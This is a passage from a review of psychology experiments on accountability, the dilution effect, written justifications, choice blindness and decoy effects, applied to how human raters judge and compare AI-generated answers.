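Tetlock and Boettger scored these thoughts for integrative complexity, the measure used in the experiment on political opinions. Among participants who read irrelevant facts about Robert, the accountable ones averaged 2.10 and the others 1.50. Among those who read only the relevant fact, accountability made no difference to complexity. People with more complex thoughts made less extreme predictions if they had read irrelevant facts (a correlation of −0.46), but tended to make more extreme ones if they had read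 supporting facts (0.25, which was not statistically significant). Complexity explains only part of accountability's effect on predictions. In the grade task, the correlation between accountability and extremity fell from −0.36 to −0.21 when the researchers controlled for complexity.

The extra thought that removed the primacy effect in the murder case did not make people more selective either, and it hurt their judgment in the child-abuse task. Unaccountable participants in that task reacted much less to irrelevant facts than to contradictory ones. Their predictions ended up 1.45 points from the midpoint with irrelevant facts and 0.15 points with contradictory ones. For accountable participants the distances were 0.45 and 0.25, so they moderated their predictions almost as much for irrelevant facts as for contradictory ones.

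### Whether dilution is really an error

Statistically, dilution is a mistake. If study hours predict grades, they predict them just as well for a student who plays tennis. But a researcher had given participants these facts, and in ordinary conversation people don't usually mention irrelevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger acknowledge that participants may reasonably have assumed the facts were relevant, especially if they expected the researcher to ask about them. Participants had been told that they might not find the information useful, but this warning may not have overcome the assumption.

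Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, found support for this explanation. The dilution effect disappeared among participants who were warned that some of the information might be irrelevant. However, Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found at most weak support for the explanation.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to test the effect without the experimenter appearing to supply the irrelevant details. They asked people online to judge a killing in Paris and analysed 185 people's answers. Some read only that the defendant had repeatedly threatened the victim. Others also read that the defendant took long strides and wore bright clothes. When witnesses supplied the statements, the threats alone raised people's belief in the defendant's guilt by about 7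 percentage points, but the threats and the irrelevant details together lowered it by about 1. When the statements had no named source, belief rose by 9 points without the irrelevant details and 5 with them. The witness who supplied the irrelevant details was unreliable, so distrust may have contributed to the drop. Still, irrelevant details seem to dilute people's judgments even when the experimenter is not the apparent source.

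### Auditors and irrelevant evidence

Auditors also dilute their judgments, even though they deal with irrelevant information every day. According to Eilifsen and colleagues, auditors assessing the risk of fraud give less extreme judgments when irrelevant evidence accompanies the relevant evidence. Eilifsen and colleagues also cite two 1997 studies, by Hoffman and Patton and by Glover, in which accountability did not change the size of this effect. Auditors may already feel so accountable that an experimental reminder adds little, which is also how Kennedy explained why they showed no recency effect. However, *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, 2006) found that accountability affected how often internal auditors diluted their judgments and by how much. Experienced professionals therefore may not show the amplification that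 Tetlock and Boettger found in students.

Glover also found that time pressure reduced dilution. Perry (2015) attributes this to auditors concentrating on the relevant facts when they have little time. In Kruglanski and Freund's experiments, however, time pressure made primacy worse. A hurried rater may therefore rely too much on the opening of an answer but be less swayed by its trivial details, while a rater with plenty of time and a reviewer to satisfy may do the reverse.

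### One decisive error in a long answer

Suppose a rater checks a page-long answer to a medical question. The answer is polite, well organised and accurate about the history of the drug, but it recommends ten times the safe dose. Accountability could help the rater find the error, because finding it requires reading to the end and not relying on a good first impression. Accountability won't help a rater who doesn't know the safe dose and can't look it up.

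A rater who finds the error still has to decide how much it counts. Most of the answer's merits don't affect whether it is safe to follow, but a rater who expects to defend the score may feel obliged to give each some credit. With the weights from the grade task, four such merits would reduce the error's effect on the score to 55% of its full size for an unaccountable rater and 18% for an accountable one. Ten merits would reduce it to 33% and 8%. These percentages come from students guessing grades and may not apply to raters, but they suggest how a developer could end up rewarding padding, because a longer answer has room for more harmless details and each gives the rater another reason to judge the answer less harshly.

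Telling raters to separate relevant from irrelevant information may not reduce dilution. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) found that such instructions had no effect in three experiments with 259 people. Dilution disappeared only when participants removed the irrelevant items before judging. Raters could similarly strike out every passage that has no bearing on safety and score what remains. A rule that any dangerous error fails the answer would be simpler still, because raters would not have to weigh the error against anything else.

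## How well the accountability findings hold up

Most of the accountability experiments described so far tested students in a single session, with a few dozen people or fewer in each group. Whether the results apply to paid raters depends partly on how well they hold up in larger samples, among professionals and over longer periods.

Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, collected 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They conclude that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, though not only desirable ones. According to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, the most common finding is that accountable people take longer to decide. That is a sign of effort, but the dilution experiments showed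 that extra effort can make a judgment worse. The same article reports that 83% of the experiments took place in a laboratory and 73% used students, who showed larger effects than professionals.

### What a count of positive results can hide

In the review, Aleksovska and colleagues score each test of an effect 1 if the result was positive, −1 if it was negative and 0 if there was no effect. They explain in a supplement that the average shows how consistent the results are. Two positive results and one null result give (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67. They had 26 tests of the effect of accountability on the quality of decisions. Counting results this way lets them combine very different experiments, but a study of 40 people gets as much weight as one of 4,000, and the score doesn't measure how large an effect is.

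The score is also misleading if journals prefer positive results. Suppose accountability improves some judgment by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, and many researchers test it. Each experiment has 72 people, as many as Tetlock's murder-trial experiment, and half are held accountable. At that size, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.47 standard deviations, and about one experiment in eight will find one that large by luck. If all the experiments are published, the average score is about 0.12, which makes accountability look ineffective. If only the significant ones are published, the score is close to 1, and the average published improvement is nearly 0.6 standard deviations, about three times the true figure.

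It is unclear how much this has happened in accountability research, but in other research the distortion can be about as large as in this example. Ropovik, Adamkovic and Greger (2021), in *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research*, cite a comparison between meta-analyses and studies that journals had accepted before anyone collected the data. On average, the effects in those studies were a third as large as in the meta-analyses of the same effects. Aleksovska and colleagues searched mainly for published work. Their list includes three doctoral dissertations but omits two relevant studies from Virginia Tech, one of which did not find the predicted benefits.

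Direct replications, which repeat an experiment as closely as possible, would help settle the matter. Only one of the 211 works on the list, a 2007 study of employee appraisals, has the word "replication" in its title. Some of the others may also repeat earlier experiments, but most of the well-known findings seem to rest on one or two experiments each.

### Judges and regulators

Schillemans's study of regulators, described earlier, is a loose replication of the murder-trial experiment. Accountability made a measurable difference only in the third round, when judges and other legal professionals expected to explain themselves face to face. If the groups were equal in size, the reported test statistics imply that recall improved by about 0.6 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.2 to 1.0) and mistakes fell by about 0.5 (about 0.1 to 0.9), so the true effects could be slight or very large.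 According to the abstract of *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, accountability also improved decision time and prevented recency bias, but the article gives test statistics only for recall and mistakes. Accountable participants were no more likely than the others to connect the arguments for and against the chief executive instead of listing them.

Schillemans aimed for at least as many participants as Tetlock had and did not calculate how many the study needed. The third round also differed from the first two in several ways at once, with a stronger warning, a new group of professionals and two orders of evidence instead of three. The face-to-face element may have made the difference, but judges might have taken a written notice more seriously than regulators did.

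Experience seems to have had a clearer effect than accountability in the first two rounds. Students made about twice as many mistakes as the regulators. Almost half of the regulators made none, compared with 8% of the students, perhaps because the regulators were more familiar with the task. But experience did not reduce the recency effect, as the order of the evidence influenced the regulators slightly more than it influenced the students.

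### Large experiments with null results

*Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* (Axt, Yang and Deshpande, 2022) reports a much larger test. In two online experiments, 6,292 people accepted or rejected 64 applicants to a fictional academic honour society. Each application showed two grade averages, an interview score, the quality of a recommendation letter and a photograph. Half of the applicants were slightly better qualified, and attractive applicants were equally common in both halves. People tend to accept attractive applicants more readily, so the researchers tested six ways to reduce this favouritism. One warned participants that researchers would review their performance for errors. Another was a delay that hid the response buttons for the first four seconds.

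Axt and colleagues used the signal detection measures introduced earlier to calculate how well each participant told better applicants from worse ones, and how much lower the participant's threshold was for attractive applicants than for the others. The table compares accountability and the delay each with no intervention, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative number in the last column means less favouritism.

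| Measure | Experiment | Change in discrimination | Change in favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | First | −0.02 (−0.15 to 0.10) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.16) |
| Accountability | Second | −0.03 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.00 (−0.14 to 0.15) |
| Four-second delay | First | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.34) | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.11) |
| Four-second delay | Second | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.48) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) |

The accountability warning neither reduced favouritism nor helped people tell the applicants apart. The intervals for its effects are narrow enough to rule out all but a small benefit. The delay did help people tell the applicants apart, raising d′ from 1.01 to 1.13 in the first experiment and from 0.92 to 1.08 in the second, but it did not reduce favouritism. Rehearsing a plan to ignore the faces reduced favouritism but did not improve d′. When Axt and colleagues described the measures to 902 other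 people, nearly half expected accountability to work, but only about three in ten expected the delay to.

Sorting applications is fairly similar to approving or rejecting AI outputs, so this is some of the most relevant evidence on accountability. But the warning was brief and came from strangers on the internet, so many participants may not have felt accountable. The benefit of the delay also may not carry over to rating AI outputs, because four seconds is a long time for looking at five items on a card but not for reading two long answers.

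Tetlock told Beck in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability make people more self-critical and less prone to bias. Tetlock added that accountability almost always influences decisions in some way, for better or worse. However, the warning that Axt and colleagues used doesn't seem to have influenced decisions at all.

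In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) used a more convincing method to make people feel accountable and still found no benefit. They studied the tendency to judge wrongdoers more kindly when one benefits from the wrongdoing. In one experiment, 967 people did a typing task and were told that they had made about twice as many mistakes as another participant. A fictitious "decider" then divided a penalty between the two. People rated the decider's moral character at 4.33 out of 7 if the decider had unfairly charged them the smaller share, and at 4.13 if the decider had fairly charged them the larger one. Having to justify the rating in writing did not significantly change this difference.

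In the next experiment, 644 participants rated wrongdoers in stories, such as a student who cheats in an exam, and half were told to expect a recorded interview about their reasons. People whose own interests were involved rated the wrongdoer at 3.10, and the others at 2.73. Accountability again had no detectable effect on the gap. In a third experiment, with 628 people, half were asked to justify their ratings by standards such as justice, which did not help either. Everyone in that experiment was accountable, so it could not test the effect of accountability itself. A final experiment with 641 people found no reduction in bias either among those who expected to explain how they had reached their judgments (process accountability) or among those who expected to defend the accuracy of their judgments (outcome accountability).

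Despite the large samples, these null results are less precise than those of Axt and colleagues. Lu and colleagues chose the interview experiment's sample size to detect the bias itself, but detecting a change in the bias takes many more people. By a rough calculation from their figures, the margin of error for the change was about 0.35 points, nearly as large as the bias, which was 0.37 points. Accountability could have removed most of the bias, or nearly doubled it, and still produced a null result. The groups also differed less than the researchers intended. When participants rated how much they expected to have to explain themselves, on a scale where 4 meant "not sure", the accountable group averaged 5.50, but the control group already averaged 4.61.

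Lu and colleagues' results are also a reason not to rely on a single successful experiment. Explaining the self-interest bias to participants eliminated it in their first experiment, but the same explanation had no significant effect in their final experiment, which used different scenarios.

### People who rate other people's work

Performance appraisal is closer to AI rating than moral judgment is, because appraisers score work for an employer who will use the scores. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 undergraduates played managers in two sessions over two weeks. They watched video scenes of four subordinates and then rated them. The researchers decided how many good and bad scenes each subordinate appeared in, so they knew what the ratings should have been. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter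 in writing rated more accurately. However, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) found in two experiments on a different task that justifying each judgment did not make people more accurate.

Mero and Motowidlo also told some students that their subordinates' previous ratings had been too low. Among these students, the accountable ones gave higher ratings than the others. The Virginia Tech study mentioned earlier, *The social context of accountability*, found that accountable raters gave lower ratings when they knew of a supervisor's poor opinion. Its 191 participants, all women, rated an interviewer, and half of them learned the supervisor's view. The loss of accuracy was in "elevation", meaning that the overall level of the ratings was further from the correct one.

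An error in elevation is like a threshold set in the wrong place. It doesn't necessarily change which of two outputs a rater prefers, but it matters a lot when the rater is deciding whether an answer is good enough. If a company tells accountable raters "you have been too generous lately", they will probably become stricter whether or not the feedback is correct.

In the same study, accountable raters who did not know the supervisor's view did not think in more complex ways or rate more accurately, although Tetlock's model predicts that they would do both. This conflicts with Mero and Motowidlo's main result, and the studies differ in too many respects to tell why. Some raters in the Virginia Tech study expected feedback on their justifications, some expected a reward for accuracy and some both, so each group was probably small and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

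In the second Virginia Tech study, *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), undergraduates were told that they would have to justify their ratings to one of their professors. The study included an extra control group to check whether accountability makes people shift towards a known view, and the results raised doubts about Tetlock's conclusions on this point. The raters seemed preoccupied with the possibility of giving someone a bad rating. People who rate AI outputs have less reason to worry about this, since nobody's career depends on the score.

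Raters' accuracy also seems to depend on whom they answer to. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, describe a 2007 experiment in which raters were more accurate when they answered to people of higher status or to a mixed audience, and gave inflated ratings when they answered to people of lower status. They also cite a 2005 study in which accountability made appraisals more accurate by reducing two common errors. One is the halo effect, in which one good quality raises the ratings of all the others. The other is the contrast effect, in which average work looks poor because it follows excellent work. Both could easily affect raters who score one answer after another on several criteria.

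Harari and Rudolph (2017), in *The effect of rater accountability on performance ratings*, combined the appraisal studies in a meta-analysis. As Lu and colleagues summarise it, the effect on ratings varies greatly. It depends on

- whether raters answer to the person they are rating or to a superior,
- whether they must justify their ratings or only put their names to them,
- whether the study takes place in a laboratory or a workplace, and
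- the direction of the rating, for example whether employees are rating their managers or the reverse.

An average across such different situations would be a poor guide to any one of them. Raters of AI outputs usually work in a real job and answer to a superior. Studies that combine these conditions with a known correct rating are hard to find, because real jobs rarely provide one. Field studies have therefore measured other things, such as differences between groups, and their results conflict. The field experiment on racial gaps mentioned earlier found no evidence of a benefit. But Hall and colleagues describe a 2004 field experiment in which white sales managers read similar résumés from applicants presented as black or white. Managers who were not accountable were more likely to recommend hiring the white applicants, while accountable managers tended to rate the black applicants more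 positively.

### When accountability comes and goes

Nearly all of these experiments measured judgments while people still expected to answer for them. Solomon and colleagues found that people tend to reverse unbiased decisions once accountability drops. This matters for spot checks on a rating platform, where supervision varies because reviewing every rating would cost almost as much as doing the work twice.

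In *Does accountability always work?*, Roddel (2021) attributes the reversal to regret. People who set aside a preference under pressure imagine what would have happened if they had followed it, and they follow it when the pressure eases. People who acted on a bias from the start seem to feel proud of their decisions, which may be why later accountability doesn't change them.

Solomon's team examined the chief executives of large American companies, Supreme Court decisions that the justices later revisited in similar cases, managers' recollections of real decisions, and hypothetical scenarios. This variety of evidence makes the pattern more believable, but CEOs and justices were not randomly assigned to high or low accountability, and people may misremember why they made a decision. The biases were also ones that people could recognise in themselves, such as political views or loyalty to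 a friend. Raters who overrate confident answers without noticing have no suppressed preference to regret, so their ratings might just become careless again.

Roddel reports that companies relying on accountability may need to apply it consistently. They could do this by checking ratings at random, without reviewing every one. If a platform reviews a random 2% of ratings, someone who submits 100 a day has an 87% chance of at least one review that day and can't predict which ratings will be reviewed. If the platform did the same number of reviews but did them all in the first week of each month, raters would know that nobody was checking for the other three weeks. Test questions with known answers have a similar weakness if raters learn to recognise them, because raters can then take care only on those questions.

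Permanent accountability may also wear people down, which an experiment lasting an hour or two is unlikely to reveal. Several workplace studies that Hall and colleagues review link accountability to tension and emotional exhaustion, although others link it to greater job satisfaction. In one study, employees with more control over their work did not suffer this strain. Raters who must follow detailed instructions often have little of that control.

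## What writing down reasons does to a judgment

When a rating form has a box for reasons, raters have to put a justification into words, and they can expect someone to read it. Most of the accountability experiments tested only the effect of that expectation. In Tetlock's experiments on political opinions and on dilution, even the anonymous participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts, so the differences between groups came from expecting to be questioned, not from the writing. But writing down reasons can change a judgment even when nobody will ask about it.

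### Reasons for liking a jam

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the procedure. The students tasted five jams, which the researchers had chosen to range from good to bad. Before rating them, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The other half wrote down why they had chosen their university major.

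The ratings of the students who had written about their major correlated 0.55 with the experts' (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For the students who had analysed the jams, the correlation was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. For example, chunkiness is easy to write about, so it may count for too much in the rating even if it had little to do with how much someone enjoyed the jam.

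In Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that evaluating many attributes makes people's judgments more moderate, so that they distinguish less between the options. Irrelevant facts have a similar effect in the dilution experiments. Rating forms that require a score for each of several qualities could also make judgments more moderate.

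In their MIT Press Reader article, the psychologists Newell and Shanks doubt that the jam experiment shows the harm of thinking too much. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have forgotten or confused the tastes. In an early version, five people gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', though five is too few to prove anything. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had written, in case the researchers checked for consistency. Direct replications are hard to find.

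Raters can reread both outputs while they write, so they shouldn't have the memory problem, but they might well adjust their scores to match their reasons. The harm probably also depends on what they are judging. Taste is hard to put into words, and an expert's opinion of a jam is not a correct answer in the way that a date or a sum is. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that attitudes formed by thinking about reasons might even be better informed than first reactions. Asking for reasons can help with trick questions, where the obvious answer is wrong. A rater can easily state an important reason such as "the total in the last line is wrong", but explaining why one condolence letter is kinder than another is more like explaining a preference for a jam.

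### Reasons while learning a task

In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) used tasks with right answers. Participants estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. People can do this by working out a rule, such as "long legs add a lot and spots add a little", or by remembering similar bugs and giving a similar number.

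Hoffmann and colleagues expected people to rely more on rules when they had to explain their judgments. In their first experiment, with 144 participants, the features multiplied one another's effects, and remembering similar bugs worked better than a rule, so justification should have made people less accurate. In the second, with 110 participants, the toxicity was a weighted sum of the features (four times the first, plus three times the second, plus twice the third, plus the fourth). A rule worked well here, so justification should have helped.

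Each participant made 250 practice judgments and learned the correct value after each one. On 20 randomly chosen trials, people in the justification group had to explain the judgment they had just made so that another person could reproduce it. The closer that person came, the better the explainer's chance of winning a €50 voucher. The first experiment also had a group that divided each of 20 judgments into the contributions of the four features, without writing for a reader. This nearly separates analysing a judgment from expecting someone to read the analysis. Finally, everyone judged 15 new bugs without feedback or explanations.

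| Experiment | Group | People | Average error on new bugs | Judged mainly by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (remembering works better) | Justified some judgments | 49 | 6.2 | 49% |
| First | Divided some judgments into parts | 47 | 5.7 | 36% |
| First | Neither | 48 | 5.5 | 44% |
| Second (a rule works well) | Justified some judgments | 55 | 6.2 | 78% |
| Second | Neither | 55 | 5.8 | 87% |

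None of the differences in the table is good evidence of an effect. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads suggests that, compared with giving no explanation, justification could have reduced error by up to 0.3 points or increased it by up to 1.7 points in the first experiment. In the second, it could have reduced error by up to 0.3 points or increased it by up to 1.1. A large benefit is unlikely, but some harm is possible.

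Justification did reduce confidence slightly. Participants estimated how far off each judgment was, and these estimates rose by about 0.2 standard deviations straight after a justification, but confidence recovered on the next trial. Explaining a judgment seems to have made people doubt it without making them better at the task. Reasons don't always lower confidence, though. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) mention an experiment in which people analysed their reasons for acting in a certain way, then predicted their own behaviour less accurately and with more confidence.

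People's explanations were a poor guide to how well they did the task. Hoffmann and colleagues scored how much information each person's explanations contained, and the correlation between that score and success was −0.03 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second. With about 50 people per group, a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Still, a company that kept the raters with the best explanations could easily end up with good writers who were no better than the others at spotting errors.

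Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that 20 explanations may have been too few to change people's habits, and that expecting an interview might have put more pressure on participants. Participants also earned money for accuracy and saw the right answer after every practice judgment, so they may have had little to gain from explaining themselves. Raters seldom get such feedback. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite accounting research by Ashton from the early 1990s, in which stating reasons improved accuracy even without social pressure.

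### The reasons people give and the reasons they have

A rater may prefer an answer because it sounds confident but sincerely say they chose it because it was clearer. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have "little or no introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". They distinguished mental contents, such as a feeling of liking something, from the processes that produce them, according to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*. On this view, raters know which answer they like but have to work out why, much as an observer would, and may settle on a plausible reason that did not affect their preference.

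Later reviewers questioned Nisbett and Wilson's idea of a "process" and argued that introspective access is hard to test unambiguously. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far, but the dispute has continued. Sher and Winkielman (2014), replying to an article by Newell and Shanks, accept that poor measures of awareness weaken the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions, but think that Newell and Shanks understate this evidence.

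Experiments on choice blindness show this more directly. Lars Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people at a market stall choose between two jams or two teas. They then asked them to try their favourite again and explain their choice, but secretly gave them the one they had rejected. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Jarrett (2010), in *What do I want?*, reports that even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, fewer than 20% noticed at the time, and fewer than half said they had suspected anything once told of the switch. Wu's participants also rarely noticed the swapped AI answers.

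Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they did not make, but not that their original choice was baseless. A rater who rejects an answer because of a false date and then writes down the date is probably giving the real reason. However, a reviewer who reads only the explanation can't easily tell this rater from one who chose on impulse and looked for a reason afterwards. Asking for the reason first doesn't fully solve the problem, because the jam tasters wrote their reasons before their ratings, and the reasons may have distorted the ratings.

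### When only a rejection requires extra work

Some forms let a rater approve with one click but require a written explanation for a rejection. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a similar arrangement with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and knew which ones were wrong. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. Entering a correction differs from writing a reason, but both make rejection more work than approval.

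Each worker checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one. Workers who had to supply a correct value missed more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. In signal detection terms, they seem to have had a lower threshold for accepting a figure.

In their abstract, Beck and colleagues focus on the harm, saying that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept errors. In a simple comparison, however, workers who had to supply a value were right slightly more often (68% against 66%, p = 0.028). A regression that also adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent found no difference in accuracy.

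The effect of any shift in threshold on accuracy depends on how many of the answers are wrong, so neither result would necessarily hold for a different mix of right and wrong answers. If nearly all the figures had been wrong, accepting more of them would have lowered accuracy.

Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in corrections to people avoiding effort. But some of the drop in false alarms may have come from workers who suspected a figure, looked for the right one and found that the AI had been right. The experiment cannot separate this benefit from the effect of avoiding effort.

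Raters who must correct the answers they reject have a reason to approve them, so Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the answers and another correct those that the first group rejects. A platform could also ask for an equally long explanation whichever verdict the rater gives. Raters would then type the same amount either way, but some verdicts would still take more thought because they are much harder to defend.

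The experiment also tested bonus pay by telling half of the workers that the most accurate 10% would receive an extra £0.75 on top of the usual £1.95. The bonus did not improve their accuracy, perhaps because it was worth only 7.5 pence per person on average. Many of the mistakes also seem to have come from not knowing the reporting rules, which neither a bonus nor a text box would have taught. Workers caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand those rules, compared with 82% of the errors in which the figure itself was misspelled or made up and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong year or category.

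Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Compared with people who viewed AI favourably, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Requiring raters to justify rejections might harm performance most among those who already tend to trust the AI, but Beck and colleagues do not report testing this.

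### Written reasons in preference data

Developers who collect comparisons of AI answers sometimes collect reasons too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the chip company Nvidia, released what they believed to be the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people. The data-labelling firm Scale AI supplied the raters, and three to five of them judged most pairs of answers. Each rater first scored both answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The rater then said which answer was better and by how much, or that neither was valid, and explained the choice in a free-text box. Because every verdict required an explanation, raters could not avoid writing one by choosing a particular verdict.

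The explanations averaged about four sentences. Wang and colleagues discarded the 7.6% that did not make clear which answer was better. They also made a smaller set with one explanation per pair, picked at random from those written by raters who agreed with the overall verdict. This is a sensible way to match explanations to labels, but it leaves out the objections of raters who disagreed, one of whom may have noticed an error that the others missed.

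Wang and colleagues then used the explanations to train a model that compares two answers, writes a justification and names the winner. The model scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a test of how often a model prefers the better of two answers. The same kind of model scored 90.0% when trained only on which answer had won. They suspect that a model learns what makes an answer better more effectively by working it out for itself than by imitating people's explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 examples and gave raters little guidance on what to write, so longer or more structured explanations might have helped.

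This comparison tests how useful reasons are as training data. It cannot show whether writing reasons led raters to choose better answers, because no group of raters chose without writing them. The high agreement in the final dataset doesn't show this either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying ratings and pairs without a clear winner.

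Wang and colleagues also had a language model classify what the explanations mentioned. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% and correctness in 61.4%, but stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness in only 5.9%, and agreement with the user or imitation of the user's style in 1.4%. They take this as a sign that their instructions kept raters focused on substance, and they may be right. But the instructions also told raters to put following the prompt first and correctness second, so raters knew which reasons they were expected to give. A rater swayed by a friendly tone could sincerely write that the answer was more helpful. Raters also preferred the second answer more often than the first (41.6% of pairs against 36.5%). This could be because better models had written more of the second answers, but if the order did sway raters, they are unlikely to have given it as a reason. A better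 test of what influences raters is to change one feature of an answer, such as its tone or position, and see whether their choices change.

Reasons can help train a model even when the rater did not write them. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, gave a language model pairs of answers with the winner marked and had it explain why the winner was better. They added these explanations to a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The resulting model needed as little as a third of the data and was less prone to long-winded answers. However, a model told to explain why the marked answer is better will also justify that choice when the rater marked the wrong one.

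Raters can choose an answer and then ask a chatbot to justify the choice, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that they read both answers carefully. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that more detailed questions might help people reflect on their judgments. Raters' responses to such questions would also be easier to check. For example, a platform could ask raters to mark the sentence that contains the error and link to a source that contradicts it. Raters could still use a chatbot for this, but a reviewer could open the source and see whether they were right.

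## The preference for options that are easy to defend

When people can't decide which of two options is better, they often pick the one they can give a better reason for. Psychologists call this reason-based choice. This does no harm when the reason concerns something important, but some options are easy to defend even though they are no better than the alternatives. A manager torn between two job applicants may hire the one from the more famous university because nobody will question that choice. An option's defensibility is how easy it is to give respectable reasons for choosing it, regardless of its quality.

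*Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013) describes a 1993 experiment by Shafir in which people's decisions did not show a consistent preference between two options. One option was mediocre in several respects, and the other mixed very good features with very bad ones. The mixed option did better when people had to choose one of the two, but worse when they had to reject one. Its extreme features seem to have given people good reasons for either decision.

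### A worse option that helps a similar one

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students at three American universities to choose between products, most described by two numbers. In one choice, the cheaper beer cost $1.90 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 65, while the other cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. When these were the only options, 31% of the students chose the cheaper beer.

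Some students had a third option, a beer with a rating of 65 that cost $2.20. Hardly anyone chose it, because it cost more than the $1.90 beer and was no better, but the share of students who chose the $1.90 beer rose to 43%. For other students, the third option had a rating of 75 and cost $3.10, which made it clearly worse than the $2.80 beer. The share who chose the $1.90 beer then fell to 19%.

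In the attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto first reported in 1982, adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. Researchers call the inferior option the decoy and the option that beats it the target. The decoy doesn't help people decide whether price or quality matters more, but it gives them a reason to choose the target, because the target is better than the decoy.

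Simonson also had 21 graduate students think aloud while they chose. One had rated distance as far more important than variety in a supermarket, and began by choosing the nearest shop. The student then switched to a farther shop after noticing that it was closer than another one and stocked more. Students who chose a target without first declaring one feature more important than the other tended to deliberate longer than the rest, and more often said the decision was hard. The decoy therefore seems to break ties after careful thought has failed to settle the choice. If so, asking people to think harder won't necessarily remove its influence.

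### The appeal of the middle

The compromise effect is a preference for options that lie between two extremes. Simonson's students chose between a $350 television with a picture quality of 85 and a $299 one with a picture quality of 80. Some could also choose a much better set for $503, and others a much worse one for $146. When the $299 television was in the middle, 48% of students chose it, compared with 23% when it was the cheapest. For the $350 television, the shares were 51% when it was in the middle and 43% when it was the most expensive.

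Adding a very cheap television made the next cheapest look like a sensible compromise, although one would expect the new one to take most of its buyers from the television most like it. Across 11 such comparisons, including calculators and mouthwash, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle.

### What changes when people expect to justify a choice

Simonson randomly assigned the 372 students to two groups. He promised one group total confidentiality. He had the other group initial every page and told them that a booklet would list their choices by name, that the class would evaluate those choices and that they might have to justify them. The table shows how often the students chose each beer and each of two cars, depending on which option the decoy favoured.

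| Option | Confidential, decoy favours it | Confidential, decoy favours its rival | Accountable, decoy favours it | Accountable, decoy favours its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer | 42% | 26% | 44% | 11% |
| $2.80 beer | 67% | 57% | 87% | 53% |
| Car with the smoother ride | 59% | 29% | 65% | 17% |
| Car with the better mileage | 69% | 31% | 83% | 34% |

Moving the decoy changed an option's share by about 24 percentage points on average when choices were confidential, and by 41 points when students expected to justify them. In Simonson's statistical model, being the target multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 3.2 in private and 5.0 under accountability. The 95% interval for the increase between these two multipliers runs from 7% to more than 100%, and the true uncertainty may be greater because the model treated choices by the same student as independent.

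The accountable students also favoured the better beer. Even when the decoy made the $1.90 beer the target, they were hardly more likely to choose it than the students who chose in private. Simonson suspects that they expected their classmates to think more highly of someone who bought the better beer, which would be an example of the acceptability heuristic.

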